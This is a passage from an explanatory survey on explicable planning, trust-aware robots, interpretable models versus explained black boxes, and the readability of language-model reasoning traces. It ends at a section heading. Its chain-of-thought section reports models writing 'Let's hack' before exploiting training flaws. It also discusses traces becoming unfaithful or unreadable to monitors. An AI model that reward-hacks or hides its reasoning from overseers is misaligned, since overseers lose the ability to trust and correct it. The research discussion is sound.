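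In their example, a supervisor wrongly believes that one path is clear, that another is blocked by fire and that a door is locked. Most of the robot's actions cost 10. When a message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and sends two messages, one about each path. When a message costs 100, the robot goes through the door instead. Opening the door shows the supervisor that it was unlocked, so the robot only has to send one message, saying that the path the supervisor thought was clear is blocked. The best route costs 80 and the route through the door about 100, so the robot should switch when a message costs more than about 20.

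The remaining message is needed because a plan can look possible but not optimal. The supervisor can see that the door route works but would still wonder why the robot didn't take a shorter path. When the researchers replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for plans that don't, the robot took the same route and sent no message.

This method also tends to be faster than MEGA's search. On 75 test problems from five domains, it solved 39 within the time limit, compared with 22 for the fast version of MEGA. Most of the difference came from one domain, in which it solved all 15 problems and MEGA solved one. However, the method relies on the observer watching at the right moment and drawing the right conclusion. For example, a supervisor who looks away while the door opens will still think it is locked.

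Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, apply a similar idea without any messages. Most explicable planners assume that the person's expectations stay fixed, but people revise them as they watch. Hanni and Zhang therefore score each action by how likely the observer is to expect it after seeing the earlier ones. In simplified form, the score of a plan with $T$ actions is

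$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_h(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

and the planner weighs this against the plan's cost.

In one example, a robot collecting four valuables from a burning building needs to avoid heat, but its supervisor doesn't know this. The supervisor expects it to take the shortest path, along a corridor near the fire. If the robot starts by avoiding that corridor, the supervisor can guess that it is avoiding heat. The robot's most efficient plan would then take it through a short passage beside the fire, which would confuse the supervisor. A slightly longer plan avoids that passage too, as the supervisor would by then expect. This plan is a little less efficient, but it fits one simple explanation and is still more efficient than following the supervisor's original expectations throughout.

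In Hanni and Zhang's simulations, the observer's estimated beliefs moved towards the robot's true model, but slowly, because most actions fitted several models. An agent that needs its supervisor to understand something quickly would do better to explain it directly.

### Trust over repeated tasks

MEGA treats each task separately, but people who work with a robot for months may come to accept surprising plans without an explanation. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) propose that a robot do what people expect while they get to know it, and switch to its most efficient plans once they trust it.

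In one model, a supervisor's trust in a robot has several levels, and a more trusting supervisor is less likely to watch. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. If the supervisor watches a surprising plan, trust may fall and they may stop the robot before it finishes. If they aren't watching, they see only that the robot finished its task, and trust rises. The robot chooses the kind of plan with the lowest expected cost over the long run. With four trust levels, it usually chose explicable plans at the lower two and optimal plans at the upper two.

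Zahedi and colleagues tested this policy with 79 people, nearly all students, over ten rounds of a game. In each round, players could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling pictures. They lost points if the robot failed, but could stop it if it seemed to be going wrong. The researchers compared their policy with robots that always chose the explicable plan, always chose the optimal one, or chose at random.

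On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the new policy, 0.55 with random choices and 0.39 when the robot always took its optimal plan. Both differences from the new policy were statistically significant. Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that was always explicable, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

The total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 156 with the new policy and 3,170 with the always explicable robot. The robot's task depended on the player's level of trust, and most of the gap comes from the task at the highest level, where the explicable plan cost 500 and the optimal plan 19. On the other three tasks, the explicable plan cost 2 to 9 units more than the optimal one. The experiment shows that the policy can greatly reduce the total cost when the explicable plan costs far more than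 the optimal one, but the size of the reduction depends on the tasks the researchers chose.

The policy also works partly because people stop looking. From the other three groups' behaviour, the researchers estimated that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. A supervisor who looks up at that stage will see a robot that seems to have changed its habits, and may understand why no better than on the first day, because expected behaviour hasn't corrected their map. Sending explanations in the early rounds would avoid this. Zahedi and colleagues' model allows it, but counts a plan that people expected and a plan that they accept after an explanation as equally good for trust. They leave open whether the two have the same effect on people's trust in practice.

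Trust earned by meeting expectations is weak evidence that the robot's other plans are sound. Zahedi and colleagues assume the robot's model is correct, so nothing goes badly wrong when nobody is watching. Where the robot might be mistaken, they suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot doesn't encourage people to stop checking altogether.

In some repeated encounters, being predictable has a cost of its own. Drivers who learn that a self-driving car always gives way may stop letting it merge. Earlier controllers dealt with this by making the car hard to predict, which made people trust it less. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, instead give the car an explicit weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

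$$\beta \, C_{\text{influence}} + (1 - \beta) \, C_{\text{trust}}$$

The first penalty rises when other drivers come to expect the car to give way, and the second rises when its behaviour becomes erratic. In repeated lane merges, the controller performed about as well as unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more. The other driver doesn't supervise the car, and the two may have different goals. The car benefits if the driver believes it will insist on merging, even when it would in fact give way.

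## Readable decision rules and explained black boxes

Planning researchers mostly ask whether a person can make sense of a particular plan. In machine learning, where a program learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones, the debate is usually about the rule itself. Developers can build an *interpretable model*, a rule that people can read directly. Or they can build a *black box*, whose workings people can't read, and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its decisions from a separate method.

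Interpretability has no formal definition, as the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes, but short decision trees and formulas with few terms usually count as interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that a black box can be unreadable because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

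Secrecy is the main problem with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model fits in four lines:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
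- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

### Readable workings and expected decisions

A readable rule can produce decisions that surprise people, and a black box can do exactly what they expect:

| | Decision the person expects | Decision that surprises the person |
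|---|---|---|
| **Readable workings** | The Florida model predicts an arrest for someone with ten prior offences. | The Florida model predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. |
| **Unreadable workings** | An air-quality model reports dangerous air during a wildfire. | An air-quality model reports ideal air while ash settles on people's cars. |

The case in the bottom right corner happened during the California wildfires of 2018, when Google displayed air quality readings from BreezoMeter. The company's proprietary model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while several other sources rated it dangerous. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong.

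Someone surprised by the prediction for the 19-year-old can find the reason in the first line of the model. They may object that the rule ignores the man's clean record or treats men and women differently. Reading the rule also changes what they expect next time, so a readable model can become more explicable with use.

But making a system more readable doesn't always make it more explicable, or vice versa. According to COMPAS's documentation, people could read its formula if the company published it. Publication would make COMPAS interpretable but wouldn't change its predictions, so the first prediction each person saw would be as surprising as before. Conversely, developers can make a black box more explicable by training it to imitate people, as the developers of the Maia chess engines did.

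### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that explained black boxes are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, makes roughly this argument:

1. Post-hoc explanations do not faithfully describe what a black box computes, whereas an interpretable model is its own explanation.
2. For many problems, some interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box.
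3. When the stakes are high, a faithful account is worth the extra work of building an interpretable model.
4. So high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models wherever an equally accurate one exists.

The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't cover low-stakes uses, or problems where the black box is clearly more accurate.

### How faithful are post-hoc explanations?

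A common way to explain a black box is to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs. Rudin observes that if the simpler model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the two models agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

A model that reproduces another model's outputs may still not explain them, because the two can reach the same outputs for different reasons. In the data Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A second model could therefore predict COMPAS's scores fairly well from race, even if COMPAS never used race. The explanation "high risk because the defendant is Black" would then fit the scores but misdescribe how COMPAS produced them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial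 bias. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race, but COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A *saliency map* marks the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not why those parts count as evidence for a dog.

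The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be incomplete and still be true. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $1,000 less. The bank can check this by changing that figure and running the black box again. Rudin replies that the smallest change that matters may differ from one applicant to another, and that such statements don't help anyone combine the model's output with information that wasn't in its input. Both points limit how useful the explanation is, but they don't make it unfaithful.

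So the argument supports the weaker premise that a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful and someone has to check it. Checking is still a serious burden. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports criticism of two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, for only approximating the black box around a single case. It also warns that someone can produce a misleading explanation by altering an input too slightly for people to notice.

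### Are simple models accurate enough?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the short rule list have similar error rates. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. The interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

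Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could read some of the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

All these examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or the history of a cable. Images are harder, since no single pixel means much. Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images of that species. The network was about as accurate as the black boxes the group started from. However, it learns its own measure of resemblance, which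 users can't read, so they can see that it matched two heads but not what made them similar.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin suggests a reason why accurate simple models might be common. A limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model, and researchers call the collection of nearly best ones the *Rashomon set*. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, define it as

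$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \ell(h) \leq (1 + \varepsilon)\, \ell(h^*) \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the models under consideration, $\ell(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong, and $h^*$ is the model with the fewest errors. If the best model gets 30% of cases wrong and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the set contains every model that gets at most 31.5% wrong.

Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. Rudin takes this as a sign that the set of models that perform about equally well on a dataset is often large. If the set is large and its models vary enough, some of them probably behave much like simpler models, so those simpler models are probably in the set too.

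This is a conjecture, as Rudin's wording makes clear. A large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Even where a simple one exists, someone has to find it. The algorithm behind the Florida rules, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

At $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The designer chooses $\lambda$ to set the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, much as $\alpha$ in MEGA sets the trade-off between a plan's cost and the length of its explanation. CORELS found the best list for Broward County in under a minute, but problems of this kind are very hard to solve in general.

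Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. Two models might each be wrong about 30% of defendants, but about different defendants. If a court replaced a black box with a simple rule list of the same accuracy, it might keep some people in jail whom it would have released, and release others whom it would have kept there. The overall error rate doesn't show whether the change is fair to them.

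Other researchers doubt that simple models work well enough in enough cases. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review article, says that simple models can't handle many interesting real-world problems. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, describe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious. They mention the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as one difficulty. Without such a measure, nobody can say precisely how much interpretability is lost for a given gain in accuracy.

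### What should follow for high-stakes decisions?

Besides criticizing unfaithful explanations, Rudin objects that black boxes make it hard to see what information they leave out. A judge may know something important that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for example, doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. If they could read the formula, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

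Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. Someone could stay in prison because of a typing error that nobody notices. This favors models with few inputs, and would do so even if the COMPAS formula were public.

The obstacles are partly commercial. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but would struggle to sell a four-line rule that anyone can copy. Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming the system. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become better borrowers. This isn't always possible, because some useful signs of risk are easy to fake.

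Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule may be more useful in practice because it would still apply when the black box is only slightly better, while a seller could avoid the ban by showing that small advantage.

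The choice is hardest when the black box performs better. The genomics review cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. Rudin's rule doesn't contradict this, because it applies only when performance is equal. She says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience can't rule one out.

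### Measuring the gap

In a September 2026 comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of black box and an interpretable model on the same ordinary tables of data. They also tested how well they could predict outcomes using only explanations of the black boxes.

Their interpretable model was *additive*. It draws one curve for each feature, reads off a value from each curve, and adds the values together:

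$$f(x) = a_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

In a model that predicts diabetes, one curve might show how the prediction changes with age and another how it changes with weight. A person can look at each curve separately.

SHAP explains a single prediction by dividing it into a contribution from each feature. To turn these explanations into a predictor, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the contributions at different values of each feature, which gave them one curve per feature. They then added up the curves without adjusting them to fit the outcomes.

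The scores are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with diabetes higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 83 |
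| Additive interpretable model | 0.900 | 100 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 | 105 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 | 117 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 | 155 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.500 | 500 |

The black boxes put 17 more pairs per 1,000 in the right order than the interpretable model did. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose patients recover if they take exactly one of two drugs, and half of them take each drug, independently of the other. Neither drug makes a difference on average, so both curves are flat and an additive model can't predict who will recover, although a black box could learn the pattern easily.

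An explanation made of separate curves leaves out the same interactions, which make the black box more accurate than the additive model. This supports Rudin's case, because someone who receives only the curves learns no more than they would from an interpretable model. But switching to the interpretable model would make predictions less accurate, since the black box can still use the interactions.

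The AUC measures only ranking. A model that halved everyone's estimated risk would keep the same AUC, though it might lead a doctor to leave people untreated. The figures are also averages over eight data sets, so they are a poor guide to any particular problem.

A similar AUC also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because two predictors can rank people equally well for different reasons. Selbæk and Hammer therefore also compared the rebuilt predictors with the black boxes' own outputs. The SHAP version accounted for about 80% of the variation in those outputs. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the SHAP version did worse than predicting the average every time. So the explanations contained a good deal of real, but incomplete, information about the black boxes.

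Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that none of this measures human understanding. Their spam-detection data set has 57 features. A person could read a curve for each feature, but few people would keep all 57 in mind while judging an email.

### Readable rules for some cases

A *hybrid interpretable model* uses readable rules where they work well and a black box everywhere else. Jabbar Zare and colleagues reproduce an example for predicting arrests. Its rules predict no arrest for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes, and an arrest for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest, the black box, makes the prediction for everyone else.

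The *transparency* of such a model is the share of cases that the readable rules decide. If they decide 60 cases out of 100, the transparency is 0.6. A developer can raise or lower this share to trade interpretability against accuracy, instead of choosing one kind of model for everyone.

But the average can hide differences between groups in who gets readable decisions. In the example, no rule covers defendants under 24, so they all get black-box decisions. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this disparity as the difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. On three standard data sets, they found substantial differences at intermediate levels of transparency. Adding a constraint during training reduced these differences considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

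They also found that whether a person gets a readable decision can depend on chance. Among hybrid models of nearly equal accuracy, some used a rule to decide a given person's case and others sent the same case to the black box. An applicant's right to know the reasons is weak if it depends on which of these models the developer happened to pick.

### Small trees for a robot

The examples so far involve single predictions, but an agent that acts over time needs a *controller*, which specifies an action for every situation it might meet. A planner can calculate the best controller for a small world, but the result is often a table with thousands or millions of rows. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns such tables into small decision trees.

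In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a place that needs repair while avoiding obstacles. It moves across a grid, but on each move it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. An earlier version of the tool represents the best controller exactly as a tree of 33 nodes, each either a question about the robot's position or an action.

The new tool first removes decisions that make no difference. For example, the best controller never takes the robot into the leftmost column of the grid, so the tree doesn't need to specify what to do there. This and similar simplifications reduce the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the robot's chance of success.

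The user can then allow a small loss. If $V^*$ is the best possible chance of success from the starting position and $V^T$ is the chance when the robot follows the tree, the tool requires

$$|V^T - V^*| \leq \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, five nodes are enough, two of them questions and three of them actions. Together they form a simple rule: go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

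The tool can ignore rare situations because they contribute little to the overall chance of success. If the robot reaches a group of positions with probability $p$, and bad choices there lower its chance of success by at most $\delta$, then ignoring those positions lowers the overall chance by at most $p\delta$. For example, if the robot gets there once in 500 runs and bad choices there halve its chance of success, the loss is at most $0.002 \times 0.5 = 0.001$. Small losses can add up, so the tool calculates the finished tree's success rate and puts detail back if the rate has fallen too far.

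The guarantee applies only to runs from the starting position, so it doesn't cover a robot that someone finds in a position the tree ignores. Over a million runs, a loss of 0.001 allows 1,000 extra failures. The five-node tree sometimes sends the robot up when going right would be safer, and the robot may slide into an obstacle. The best controller avoids this risk.

Kinská and colleagues tried the tool on 38 standard problems and counted trees of up to 15 nodes as small enough to explain. It produced such trees for 15 problems with no loss, for 28 with $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ and for 30 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In one problem, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the goal is for a particular process to reach a certain stage. The earlier version needed 171,373 nodes for this problem, and the new one needed one. Every choice was equally good as long as the process eventually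 took one particular step.

### Why small trees can still be hard to understand

The number of nodes is only a rough guide to how easy a tree is to understand. Kinská and colleagues point out that the questions at the nodes matter too. "Is $x$ at most 2?" is easy to answer and picture, but a question about a weighted sum of six variables also counts as one node.

A decision tree with only one node can be especially puzzling. The system takes the action in that node whenever it's available and otherwise chooses at random. Anyone can follow this rule, but it doesn't explain that the random choices do no harm because every route leads to the goal. A supervisor may still want a separate explanation of why the controller works.

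People also have to understand the features. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most applicants know what income means, but "character" could mean many things. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets. They then selected the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. The resulting models remained accurate, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations easier to understand.

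### The price of simple clusters

Mathematicians have worked out how much simplicity can worsen the results of *clustering* in the worst case. Clustering means dividing data into groups of similar items, such as a supermarket's customers. In the version called *k-medians*, each of $k$ groups has a centre, and the aim is to minimise the total distance from the items to their centres. The distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. The best groups may depend on all the features at once and be hard to describe.

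In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) studied clustering in which a small decision tree must define the groups. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the $k$ end points is a group. The *price of explainability* is the largest factor by which this requirement can raise the clustering cost.

A version of one of their examples shows how the cost arises. Six people answer three questions, and each answer counts as 1 for yes, 0 for unsure or −1 for no:

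| Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |

The best split into two groups puts the supporters in one, with centre (1, 1, 1), and the opponents in the other, with centre (−1, −1, −1). Each person is at distance 1 from their group's centre, so the distances add up to 6.

A tree with two end points can use only one of the questions. Suppose it puts everyone who said yes to the first question in one group and everyone else in the other. The supporter who was unsure about that question joins the opponents, and their distance from the centre rises from 1 to $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. This raises the total distance from 6 to 10. By symmetry, every other useful cut gives the same total, so the ratio in this example is $10/6$, or about 1.67. In the general version with $d$ questions, the ratio is at least $2 - 1/d$, and Dasgupta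 and colleagues proved that for two groups it never exceeds 2.

For more groups, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the price is at most

$$1 + H_{k-1} = 1 + \left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

The limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. It grows roughly like the natural logarithm of the number of groups, $k$. Gupta and colleagues also constructed data for which every tree has a price close to $\ln k$, so no method can guarantee a much lower price when $k$ is large.

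The sum comes from an algorithm that chooses at random among the cuts that separate at least two centres. Take a point at a small distance $d$ from its own centre and a large distance $D$ from each of the others, with every centre in a different direction. While $j$ distant centres remain, the chance that the next cut separates the point from its own centre is about $d/(jD)$. If that happens, the point ends up at distance $D$, so this step adds about $d/j$ to its expected distance. Adding these up from $j = k-1$ down to $j = 1$ gives $d \times H_{k-1}$, on top of the original distance $d$. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

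The price of explainability is much higher for *k-means*, a common method that squares distances and so gives far-away points more weight. Earlier researchers had shown that the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to $k$, and Gupta and colleagues proved that it grows at most in proportion to $k \ln \ln k$.

These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good explainable clusterings. According to *SpEx* (2025), if tree-based clustering is defined more flexibly, it can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, with no loss of quality, though the result is arguably harder to explain.

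## Written reasoning from language models

A large language model is a black box in Rudin's sense, because nobody can read its billions of internal numbers as a rule for how it decides. But many recent models write pages of text before they answer, and people can usually read that text. Researchers call it a *reasoning trace* or a *chain of thought*. If someone asks such a model for a route through a damaged building, the model might write in its trace that a corridor is blocked, then compare two other routes and check the distances before it answers.

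Users may take a model's reasoning trace for an explanation because it looks like one. The model writes the trace before answering, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can affect the decision.

### Part of the decision, or an account of it?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, the chance of a particular answer is

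$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

A model's written reasoning, or trace, is part of its decision if changing the trace $z$ changes $P(y \mid x, z)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If that probability stays the same whatever the trace contains, the model would have given the same answer anyway, and the trace is at most a commentary. Researchers can test this by altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace may be mostly for show, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes.

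Some researchers argue that on hard enough tasks, a model's written reasoning has to be part of the decision. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Results pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing it down and reading it back. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back at least nine times. It then uses its written reasoning the way a person uses paper to do long multiplication.

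On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may still do so. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the need to reason in writing from the tendency to do so. Further training could remove the tendency. The need is harder to remove, but it shrinks as models learn to do more within their layers, and researchers are experimenting with designs that can reason at length without words.

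A trace may be incomplete even when the model's answer depends on it. For example, a model comparing two job applicants might add up their years of experience in the trace but also be influenced by an applicant's name, which the trace never mentions. Changing the years in the trace would change the answer, so the trace is part of the decision. But it isn't a faithful explanation, because it leaves out the influence of the name.

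A trace also isn't written for a particular reader. Chakraborti and colleagues complained that planners' explanations were a "soliloquy", and the same complaint applies to traces. A trace about the damaged building might contain a page on distances the supervisor already knows and one line on the opening missing from the supervisor's map.

### Why training need not keep the trace readable

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever led to success more likely in future. In the simplest version, a grader looks only at the final answer, so training maximises

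$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trace $z$ doesn't appear in the reward. Two styles of working that lead to correct answers equally often earn the same reward on average, even if one is clear and the other is gibberish. If a clear style solves 80% of the problems and a garbled one solves 82%, training favours the garbled one.

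The same is true of faithfulness. A correct answer earns the full reward whether or not the trace mentions what decided it.

Traces have mostly stayed readable because models first learn to predict text written by people and keep many of its patterns. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be readable by default but warn that much more training on outcomes could make them less so. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained this way drifted away from ordinary English.

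Developers could add a reward $q(z)$ for readable traces, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) + \lambda\, q(z) \right]$$

If the clear style scores 1 for readability and the garbled one scores 0, training favours the clear style for any $\lambda$ above 0.02. But $q$ measures only how the trace looks to a grader. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a trace for its style, or for avoiding offensive content, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. A bank that rewarded a model for writing reasons its applicants accept would run the same risk.

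A reasoning trace that nobody grades can reveal intentions that the answer leaves out. Training may penalise a model for stating a bad intention in its answer, but it puts less pressure on the model to hide that intention in the trace if the grader never sees it. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces before exploiting a flaw in their training. However, training a model to give pleasing answers can also change its traces, because the same network usually writes both.

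### Traces that help models and traces that people can follow

If training shapes reasoning traces only to improve the model's performance, the most useful traces may be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this by training four small language models on questions about events that overlap in time. For example, a passage might list when someone held various posts, and the question might ask which post they held during a certain period.

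Each training example paired a correct answer with one of four kinds of trace:

- the original trace from R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek
- a summary of R1's trace in under 100 words, written by another language model
- an explanation of the answer, which that other model wrote after seeing R1's trace
- a short trace that a program built by picking out the relevant facts, so that every step was correct.

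R1's original traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones produced the least accurate models, and the summaries and explanations came in between.

The researchers then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five questions with their answers and traces, and rated the traces from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are better in the first two rows of the table and worse in the last two.

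| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow and by far the most tiring. The differences between R1's traces and the program's were statistically significant on every measure. But R1's scores for understanding were above the middle of the scale, so people didn't find its traces unintelligible.

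The ratings record how well people thought they understood. Nobody tested whether people could find a mistake in a trace or predict the answer to a new question. In one question classed under "faithfulness", the researchers asked whether the reasoning agreed with the passage, but a trace can agree with every fact in the passage and still have played no part in the model's answer.

Length may explain much of the result. R1's wordy traces tire readers, but a small model that learns to write at length can work through more steps before answering. The study used a single benchmark whose questions depend on one or two facts, so a person needs only a few sentences. It also measured only how well other models learn from the traces, so it doesn't show whether R1 itself would have done worse if it had written more clearly.

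### Traces that weaker models can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning traces by how much they help a weaker reader. ("Legible" here means easy to read and check, whereas legible behaviour in robotics reveals a goal.) They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test.

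They cut each trace off at various points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model and had it finish the problem. Let $\mu(p)$ be the share of problems that the weaker models solve after seeing the first $p$ percent of a trace. The usefulness score is the average over the $n$ cut-off points:

$$U = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} \mu(p)$$

A trace scores well if it helps early on, not only when it reaches the answer. To check that the score didn't just reward traces that mention the answer early, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the text before the answer first appeared. The models ranked much the same.

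Accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that the more accurate model always wrote the less useful traces and 0 would mean no relation. Seven of the models show how uneven the pattern is:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
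| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

The two most accurate models wrote some of the least useful traces, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to a weaker reader. The overall ranks of all 12 models have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. The correlation of −0.39 is probably stronger because it is based on each model's separate results for each set of problems.

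Longer traces tended to be more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68. A strong model that writes briefly can skip steps it does internally, which a weaker reader may need. People in Bhambri and colleagues' study preferred the short versions, but they already had the answer and only had to judge an easy argument, whereas the weaker models had to continue a hard one. Cutting a trace makes it clearer only if the reader can fill in what is missing.

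Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether whole traces had reached the right answer. In mathematics, when a checker flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with more useful traces. For science questions, this relation disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. They suggest that a weak checker can redo a line of algebra but can't work out a chemistry fact it doesn't know, however clearly the trace uses it.

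The study had no human readers, and the researchers left out the leading commercial models because their owners release only summaries of the traces. They also examined three reward models, which are programs that score text to guide training. When the researchers compared only problems that every model had solved, the reward models' scores had almost no relation to how useful a trace was. A developer who wants useful traces would therefore have to reward usefulness deliberately.

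### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

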